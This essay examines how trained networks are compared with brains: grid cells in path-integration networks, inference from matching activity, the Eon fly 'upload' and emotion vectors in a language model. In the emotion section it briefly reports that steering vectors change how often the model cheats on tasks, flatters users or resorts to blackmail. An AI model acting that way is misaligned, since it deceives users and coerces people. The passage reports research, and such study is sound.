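If learning path integration produces grid units, most networks that learn it should have them. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks with different designs and training targets. Most learned to estimate position to within 10 centimetres. Of those, fewer than 10 per cent had possible grid units, even though one unit above the threshold was enough for a network to count.

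That percentage would probably have been smaller in a broader search, because Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before. Which networks had grids matters more than the percentage. Grids appeared when the target was a *difference of softmaxes*, in which each artificial place cell has an excited centre surrounded by a ring of inhibition. Networks had no grids if their target was a pair of coordinates, or a set of place cells whose activity faded with distance from a central spot.

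The mathematics shows why the ring matters. Any pattern across the floor is a sum of waves, and for a centre of width $\sigma_E$ and a surround of width $\sigma_I$ that cancel overall, the strength of the waves with frequency $k$ is proportional to

$$\tilde f(k) = e^{-\sigma_E^2 k^2/2} - e^{-\sigma_I^2 k^2/2}.$$

Without the surround, only the first term remains, and it is largest at $k = 0$, where there is no wave. With a surround twice as wide as the centre, the peak moves to a wavelength of about $6.5\,\sigma_E$. A centre 12 centimetres wide therefore favours waves about 78 centimetres long, and three sets of such waves crossing at 60 degrees make a hexagonal grid. By choosing the width, a researcher also sets the grid's spacing. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that the spacing in their networks grew with the width.

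Real place cells have no such ring of inhibition. They also vary in size, and many fire in several places. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the artificial place cells varied sizes and several firing spots, the networks still tracked position well but the grids vanished. Even with the favourable target, nearly every network had only one module, whereas an animal has several. The earlier papers described the target as a difference of Gaussians, but their code used a difference of softmaxes. In a dense search with the Gaussian version, only one of 1,086 runs did better than the softmax networks, and two runs with the same settings but different random starts did poorly.

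### The reply, and what path integration adds

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) answered in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that grids appear robustly where their theory predicts them and not elsewhere. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. The 2022 paper had shown grids with centres 11 to 13 centimetres wide. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues examined widths from 8 to 20 centimetres and again found the result fragile, even in networks as large as those in the 2022 paper.

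Their more important point is that the theory describes which patterns help to reproduce the network's targets, a set of place cells, and does not involve movement. Sorscher and colleagues had also obtained grids from a network that received no velocity signal and so could not do path integration. This is nearly decisive evidence against the claim that hexagonal grids come from path integration. Whether animals' grids arise in a similar way remains open, though Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) consider it unlikely in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*.

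Path integration does seem to explain why all the grids in an animal's module line up. Dorrell and Whittington point out that networks trained only to encode position produce hexagonal units in two groups, rotated by 30 degrees from each other. When researchers also require path integration, the artificial grids line up too, presumably because one rule for each step can only work if the cells are shifted copies of one another. In their review, Dorrell and Whittington are less concerned about fine-tuning, since a brain could simply have the right settings, than about the unrealistic place cells.

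The review concludes that grids need three ingredients: path integration, a code from which a nonlinear decoder can read position, and biological limits such as firing rates that can't be negative. Only two models in the review, one from Dorrell and colleagues and one from Schaeffer and colleagues, produce several grid modules without having them built in. Schaeffer and colleagues, the leading critics, have therefore also built a network with grids. Their network doesn't need artificial place cells as targets, but they too knew what they were hoping to find when they designed it.

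The disputed networks had meanwhile done very well on regression. In 2021 Aran Nayebi and colleagues reported that such networks predicted recordings from the mouse entorhinal cortex nearly as well as other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the networks with the most varied activity may simply have offered the regression more to choose from. They measured variety as

$$\frac{\left(\sum_r \lambda_r\right)^2}{\sum_r \lambda_r^2},$$

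where $\lambda_r$ is the variance along each independent direction of activity. Four equal variances give 4, while variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.06. Networks with higher values had higher scores, though Schaeffer and colleagues caution that this correlation is not yet strong evidence.

### Silencing the grid units

Banino and colleagues had gone beyond resemblance by testing whether their grid units did anything. They put the network into an agent that searched for a hidden goal. On reaching the goal, the agent stored the activity of the grid layer and used it later to find the way back. The researchers silenced a quarter of the units in this stored code:

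| Units silenced | Average score |
|---|---|
| Most grid-like quarter | 126.1 |
| Random quarter | 152.5 |
| Units with patchy firing but no grid | 151.7 |

Losing the grid-like units hurt the agent's performance about 17 per cent more than losing random ones. Banino and colleagues call the effect relatively mild. They point out that the agent, unlike most animals in lesion experiments, could learn to cope with gaps because it had trained with incomplete goal codes.

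The ablation is evidence that the grid units help find goals. It can't show that they do path integration, because in this network an earlier recurrent layer keeps track of position. The grid units only receive that layer's output and have no connections to one another.

In Sorscher-type networks, the grid units are part of the recurrent layer, so the test is fairer. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, trained one with 4,096 units in three environments. Removing the most grid-like units harmed path integration about as much as removing random ones. But the network could hardly track its position after 200 units were removed from another set of 604, most of which fired in stripes across the floor. Only 56 units in this set were also among the 604 most grid-like, fewer than the roughly 89 expected by chance.

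Animals, unlike these networks, seem to rely on grid cells for path integration. Damage to the medial entorhinal cortex impairs path integration, though it also destroys many other kinds of cell. A more precise experiment by Mariana Gil and colleagues, which Dorrell and Whittington describe, removed one type of glutamate receptor from the region. This disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the animals became worse at path integration. Removing the receptors may have had other effects, so the experiment does not isolate the grid cells as well as switching off only those cells would. Still, losing the grids harms path integration in animals, while in the networks it does no more harm than losing random units, so the networks fail the test for equivalence.

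The reason seems to be that the network and the brain work differently. According to work by Chu and colleagues described in the review, each striped unit tracks movement along one direction, and the network combines these units into grids because the training target rewards grids. In the brain, some grid cells also respond to the direction of movement and appear to push the activity of the others along. Estimates of the connections between the two groups match this arrangement. The review calls the difference an open puzzle.

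Other evidence supports a role for grid cells in path integration, but not as the only solution. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* reports that grid cells follow an animal's movement during this kind of navigation, although they switch between frames of reference. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes a network that does path integration without grid cells, and concludes that grid cells and path integration do not require each other.

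### A favourable reading of both cases

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, are much more hopeful about what trained networks can reveal. They argue that training a neural network on a task under a few biological limits, mainly on energy and negative firing, may be enough to lead it to the brain's own algorithm. For instance, if firing can't be negative, two cells that represent two unrelated quantities use the least energy when each represents one of them. This would explain why single cells often have a recognisable job, and why studying them can reveal the algorithm. One of the paper's examples is dopamine neurons, which "helped us realise the brain was using temporal difference" learning.

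Whittington and Dorrell also write that networks trained to do path integration can recover the brain's precise mechanism. This is hard to reconcile with their review, which finds that standard trained networks and the brain use "fundamentally different" mechanisms. The claim may hold at a coarser level, since both systems keep a stable pattern of activity and shift it as the animal moves, but that description doesn't identify which cells do the shifting. The researchers acknowledge that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated".

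### Predicted, built in, or tested in the animal

The two histories differ most in what the researchers knew when they built the candidate.

| | Dopamine as an error term | Grids from path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Known before the comparison | The bursts and dips in trained monkeys | The hexagonal grids and their modules |
| Chosen by the modeller | What counts as a situation, and the learning rate | The targets, whose width sets the grid spacing |
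| Predicted in advance | Weak response to a blocked cue; learning after an artificial burst | Little about single cells |
| Intervention in the animal | Bursts timed to create an error | Lesions and loss of receptors, not designed to test the trained networks |

Modellers have freedom in both cases. Nobody had to adjust the equation to get the prediction for the dopamine experiments on blocking, but in the grid networks, people who wanted hexagons made the choice that produced them. Schaeffer and colleagues think it highly improbable that anyone would have predicted grid cells from these networks if nobody had already found them.

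Older, hand-built models of grid cells did better on this count. In these models, the connections between cells keep a bump of activity stable, and movement shifts it. The models predicted that two grid cells would keep the same relation to each other in every environment and even during sleep, and later recordings confirmed this. The designers had openly built in the grids, so the support for the models came from this separate prediction.

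The trained networks could still be tested in a similar way, because they make the risky prediction that cells that fire in stripes should matter more for path integration than grid cells. An experimenter would need to silence each kind of cell separately for a few seconds while an animal finds its way home in the dark. If the animal got lost only when its grid cells were silenced, the networks would have the wrong mechanism, however closely their units resembled the recordings.

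## How a loose analogy comes to pass for a demonstration

The trained grid networks, like many other candidates, owe much of their fame to a resemblance between their activity and the brain's. The usual argument is that if a network worked as the brain does, its activity would match the brain's; the activity does match, so the network works as the brain does.

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, translated arguments of this kind into formal logic and found a fallacy called *affirming the consequent*. For example, rain makes the street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because a street-cleaning lorry may have gone past.

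Some published versions look valid because they reverse the first premise: if a network's activity correlates with human data, then the network does what people do. The conclusion then follows, but Guest and Martin doubt that anyone believes the premise. If it were true, a network that didn't do what people do could not correlate with human data. Yet a network that agrees with people on ordinary photographs may call a panda a gibbon after someone changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers respond that the network needs better training or a more human-like design. Nobody concludes that the earlier agreement never existed, as the premise would require, so researchers rely on the premise only when a network succeeds.

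Guest and Martin compare the network and the brain to a digital clock and a clockwork one. Both clocks show the time, but it would be silly to infer that the digital one needs winding because the clockwork one does. Following the philosopher John Norton, they hold that such an inference depends on facts about the subject, not on the form of the argument. One sample of a chemical element is enough to establish the melting point of every sample, because elements are uniform, but one piece of wax isn't enough to establish the melting point of all wax, because different waxes are different mixtures. To infer a shared mechanism from matching activity, researchers would need to know that systems whose activity matches in this way tend to share a mechanism.

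### Weighing a match by degree

A natural objection is that science rarely works by deduction. A doctor who infers an infection from a fever is also affirming the consequent, and is often right. Guest and Martin agree that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as the fallacy, and they don't recommend deductive rules for inductive problems. But they argue that using probabilities doesn't make up for a premise that the facts don't support, and that choosing the best explanation only works if some of the available explanations are good.

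The reply is right as far as it goes. A match is evidence, but it may be so weak that it hardly matters. Write $S$ for "the mechanisms are the same", $D$ for "they are different" and $M$ for "the activity matches". Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(S \mid M)}{P(D \mid M)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(D)} \times \frac{P(M \mid S)}{P(M \mid D)}.$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. It compares how probable the match would be if the mechanisms were the same with how probable it would be if they were different. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking there is a 0.2 probability that a candidate shares its target's mechanism, and can choose between two tests (all the numbers are invented):

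| | Easy test | Demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a match if the mechanisms are the same | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Chance of a match if they are different | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.125 | 7 |
| Probability of the same mechanism after a match | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Probability of the same mechanism after a failure | 0.11 | 0.08 |

A match on the easy test raises the researcher's probability that a candidate has the right mechanism only from 0.20 to 0.22, even though a candidate with that mechanism would nearly always pass. The demanding test is better because it fails 90 per cent of the candidates that lack the right mechanism, although it also fails 30 per cent of those that have it.

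It would take 17 independent matches on easy tests to provide as much evidence as one match on the demanding test, and such matches are rarely independent. If a network can predict brain activity from sentence length in one dataset, it can probably do so in the next.

The chance of a match when the mechanisms differ is hard to estimate, because nobody can list every different mechanism. But researchers can test some. One such test was the wordless baseline that outscored GPT2-XL, which showed that a high brain score was easy to get without any language.

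The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo reaches a similar standard without giving probabilities to hypotheses. For Mayo, a claim has passed a *severe test* only if the test would very probably have produced a worse result had the claim been false. In the table, the easy test would expose a wrong mechanism 20 per cent of the time and the demanding one 90 per cent of the time. People who disagree about the starting figure of 0.2 can still agree on these rates. A test is also less severe, and a match counts for less, if the researcher kept adjusting things until the match appeared.

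### How a weak match comes to look strong

A shared word can make a claim seem probable before anyone has tested it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces artificial neural networks to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts argued that a brain cell could be thought of as a logic device that is either on or off. The units of today's networks are still called neurons, though most of them add up weighted inputs and have no ion channels, dendrites or spikes. Similarly, "attention" in a language model is a weighted average that sets how much each earlier word contributes to the processing of the current one, whereas human attention is a limited capacity to select, and people who attend to one thing often miss another. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott suggested that programmers who had named a procedure UNDERSTAND rename it G0034 and see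 whether anyone still believed that it understood.

Choosing the mapping after seeing the result makes a match easier to get. The study of picture naming in lesioned language models, for example, searched many lesions for ones that reproduced each patient's errors. Suppose each wrong mapping has a 0.1 chance of matching, as in the demanding test, but a researcher tries 20 and reports the best. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one lucky match is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 0.88. A match then raises the probability of a shared mechanism from 0.20 to only about 0.21, even if the right mapping is among the 20. Readers who hear only about the mapping that worked will think the probability is 0.64.

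Tuning the candidate's parameters has the same effect. In the grid networks, the researchers' choice of target set the grid spacing, so the spacing could hardly count as a discovery. Most good models involve some tuning, and it is harmless if a held-out test follows.

Without a comparison with an unrelated system, nobody knows how easily the match could have arisen by chance. Guest and Martin cite a cautionary 2021 paper by Meijer, which reports that neurons in the mouse brain correlate with the price of a cryptocurrency. Two quantities that both drift slowly will often correlate by chance. A neuroscientist who found the same correlation between those neurons and the mouse's behavior might well have believed it was meaningful.

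Finally, a claim can become broader between the paper and its public presentation, even though the evidence stays the same. The announcement that Abu-Hassan and colleagues' chips behave "just like the real thing" was a mild case, and a bigger one came in March 2026.

### The fly "upload"

The company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards pieces of banana, stops to clean dust off itself and then eats, while dots representing its brain flicker beside it. The announcement, quoted in Clark's (2026) post *The First whole-brain emulation*, called the simulation "a copy of a biological brain" and said that doing the same for a mouse was now a question "of scale, not of kind". Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, then wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly", according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. The press repeated the word "upload", as in Tangermann's *Researchers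 Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*.

Eon's own technical account was much more modest. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a combination of existing parts, chiefly Shiu and colleagues' brain model and a virtual fly body called NeuroMechFly, which has 87 joints. They exchange signals every 15 milliseconds:

1. An event in the virtual world activates sensory neurons in the brain model. Virtual dust, for instance, activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae.
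2. The brain model calculates what its other neurons do in response.
3. Eon reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body and converts their activity into simple orders, such as "turn", "go forward" or "groom".
4. Controllers in the body carry out the orders, and the movement changes what the fly senses next.

The walking controller, not the brain model, moves the legs, and it had already learned to imitate real flies. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn commands into coordinated steps, and Eon simulated none of them. Eon calls the activity in the visual system "decorative" because it has little influence on what the simulated fly does, and says it chose the links between brain and body by hand, somewhat arbitrarily. The model has no hunger, hormones or learning. Eon warns against treating the result as proof that wiring alone can produce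 a fly's whole range of behaviour.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a three-line script could replace the brain: if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise, walk forward. The video would look much the same. It is therefore weak evidence of a copied brain, because lifelike behaviour is nearly as probable without one.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a fly's body to a simulated worm's brain. Signals from the body's 148 sensors went to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. A trained network then converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs. The training rewarded it for imitating real flies, and the hybrid walked very realistically, although worms have no legs and this one has only 302 neurons. Brunton and colleagues call the result "biologically meaningless".

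Brunton and colleagues also think a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's brain. That is plausible, but they didn't try one, and a reviewer for the journal *eLife* asked them to. Another reviewer doubted that the result is meaningless, since worms wriggle rhythmically and their wiring may have supplied a useful rhythm. Brunton and colleagues also trained the link between brain and legs, whereas Eon set its links by hand. Their experiment therefore shows that realistic walking is poor evidence about whatever brain is attached to the legs, but not that Eon's brain model is useless.

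We could learn more about Eon's fly from two controls. The first is to shuffle the brain model's connections. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga suggests that any random network connected in this way might produce a walking fly. That seems likely, since the controller produces the walking. Feeding might well fail, because shuffling nearly always stopped the feeding neuron from firing in Shiu and colleagues' own tests. If it did, that would show that the fly's wiring helps to choose the behaviour. The second control is the three-line script, which tests whether choosing among so few behaviours requires anything like a brain. To beat the script, the model would have to predict what real flies do when the right choice isn't obvious, for example when food is both sweet and bitter.

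*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) includes a control of the first kind. It compares a fly controller built from the wiring diagram with one built from a random graph that has the same numbers of neurons and connections. Sensory, central and motor neurons behaved differently from one another with the real wiring, but much alike with the random wiring. This is useful evidence that the wiring affects the model's activity. But a random graph also lacks the long chains and densely connected hubs found in brains generally, so a stricter control would keep those features and scramble the rest. Even if the model's activity differs from a random graph's, it may not resemble a fly's.

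Even a model that passed all these tests would not be an upload in the ordinary sense. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the word implies a transfer of the original, as when someone uploads a photo, so an uploaded fly should do everything the original could. Andregg replied that uploading comes in levels. But if a simplified model built from a wiring diagram counts as a partial upload, Philip Shiu and colleagues had already made one in 2024. Shiu, who now works at Eon, told The Transmitter that the simulation is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

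A strict test of uploading would have to use one particular fly. Researchers could teach a fly to avoid a smell that most flies like, map its brain and check whether the simulated fly avoids the smell too. Nobody has done this, and Eon's model could not learn to avoid the smell on its own. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* calls for agreed criteria for success, and Eon says it is drafting a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation is.

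The word "upload" has stayed in use despite corrections. After researchers released a wiring diagram of a male fly's nervous system, hobbyists connected it to video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the code he could find and reports that most of these projects don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said that it was overtrained on a single track and made little use of what it saw. Mineault wrote on 14 September that nobody had uploaded a fly. IFLScience published *YouTuber Uploads Digital Copy Of A Fly's Brain Into Minecraft* (2026) the same day.

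### Emotions in a language model

The second claim of 2026 rests on much better experiments. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, such as "calm" or "desperate", and recorded its internal activity as it processed them. For each emotion, they averaged the activity over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed patterns that also occur in neutral text. The result was the *emotion vector*, a direction in the model's activity that goes with that emotion.

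The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentions taking a painkiller, the "terrified" vector is more active if the dose is 8,000 milligrams than if it is 1,000, though the rest of the message is identical.

Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether emotion vectors change the model's preferences. They asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud the elderly, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. They then added an emotion vector to the model's internal activations while it processed the descriptions of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' ratings by 212 points on average, enough to increase an activity's chance of being chosen from 50 to 77 per cent. Adding "hostile" lowered them by 303 points, which would reduce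 a 50 per cent chance to about 15 per cent. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a vector had a correlation of 0.85 with how strongly the vector had been associated with liked or disliked activities beforehand. They also report that the vectors influence how often the model cheats on tasks, flatters users or resorts to blackmail.

This is good evidence that the model contains representations of emotion concepts and that they affect its choices. Sofroniew and colleagues call this "functional emotions", meaning human-like patterns of emotional behaviour that depend on such representations. They state that this doesn't imply any experience of emotion and that the mechanism may be quite unlike the brain's. Anthropic's public summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), is also cautious, suggesting that models might develop machinery that "emulates aspects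 of human psychology, like emotions". It therefore claims little more than the paper does. The greater risk is that readers may take the word "emotion" to mean that the vectors do for the model what fear or joy does for a person.

A different explanation fits most of the results. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author writing a character. A novelist who writes an angry character uses the concept of anger, and the concept affects every line, but the novelist needn't be angry. Resemblance to human emotions can't settle which explanation is right. The main direction of variation among the vectors had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, but the researchers don't find this surprising, because they expect that even a simple analysis of the words might show a similar pattern. In the table's terms, this was an easy test.

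How long the activity lasts is more informative, because a person's fear can outlast its cause. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a signal that would track a speaker's emotion throughout a conversation, even while the speaker talked about something else. They trained a classifier to distinguish 15 emotions. On new dialogues of the same kinds, its accuracy ranged from 39 to 83 per cent, depending on the kind, compared with 7 per cent for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. They found no lasting state of this sort, although the model may recover the relevant emotion from earlier text. This result slightly favours the novelist explanation.

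Nobody has yet compared the effects of these interventions with the effects of emotions in people. Sofroniew and colleagues experimented only on the model and took the human ratings from an earlier study. A comparison with people should include emotions that are equally unpleasant but have different effects. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner reported in 2001 that fearful people judge risks pessimistically, while angry people judge them optimistically. If adding "afraid" and "angry" to the model moved its estimates of risk in opposite directions, the vectors would encode more than whether something is good or bad. Vectors for words such as "delicious" and "rotten", which are pleasant or unpleasant but not emotions, would be a useful control.

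A model trained on human writing could pass this test just by reproducing how angry people talk. In a harder test, researchers would add the vector while the model processes a dull paragraph, stop adding it, and then ask the model about something unrelated. If the effect carried over and faded as a mood does in people, it would be harder to defend the explanation that the model only portrays anger, as a novelist does.

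### What an analogy is good for

Analogies are still worth using. The philosopher Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), divided an analogy into three parts. When physicists compare a gas to a collection of billiard balls, the *positive analogy* is the properties the two are known to share, such as motion and collisions, and the *negative analogy* is those they are known not to share, such as colour. The *neutral analogy* is the properties nobody has checked yet. Hesse thought this part makes a model useful because it suggests what to test next.

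Emotion vectors and human emotions are both arranged from unpleasant to pleasant, which is the positive part of the analogy. The negative part includes the racing heart, which the model lacks. Whether the model's "anger" and "fear" affect judgements of risk differently has not been tested, so it belongs to the neutral part. An analogy passes for a demonstration when someone counts the neutral part as positive without doing the experiment.

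An analogy can be fruitful even when it is wrong. McCulloch and Pitts were trying to describe the nervous system, and their comparison of neurons to on-off devices led to artificial neural networks, though real neurons turned out to be far more complicated.

Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026), in *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind*, show how to keep a comparison with the brain within bounds. Their system stores information as long strings of 0s and 1s and has to *bind* items to roles, so that "the book on the table" stays distinct from "the table on the book". It shifts the item's digits along and combines them with the role's digits by a rule called XOR ($\oplus$), which gives 1 where two digits differ and 0 where they agree:

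$$\text{Bind}(R, F) = R \oplus \text{shift}(F).$$

If the role $R$ is 1011 and the item $F$ is 0110, shifting the item one place to the left and moving its first digit to the end gives 1100. Combining that with the role gives 0111. Combining 0111 with the role again gives back 1100, and shifting that one place to the right recovers 0110 exactly. Many other ways of binding recover only an approximation of the original item.

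The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that a mind needs to put parts together and recover them, and Chuma and colleagues think a circuit in the hippocampus does something similar. But near the start of the paper they deny that the brain is "literally a shift register", the component that moves digits along. They say exact recovery holds in silicon but only approximately in noisy tissue, and that they have run no cognitive experiments and haven't measured the hardware's speed or power use. They also describe a result that would refute one of their own claims.

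The weakest part of the paper is Chuma and colleagues' argument that the theories of Marcus and the philosopher Paul Thagard converge with the hippocampus on the same algebra, which would suggest that any adequate mind needs it. But by the paper's own account, Marcus left the algebra open and Thagard adopted a different one that loses information. The two theories and the hippocampus all need a way to bind things and take them apart again, and other operations can do that too. To test whether a mind needs this particular algebra, someone could build the same system around one of those operations and see what it can no longer do.
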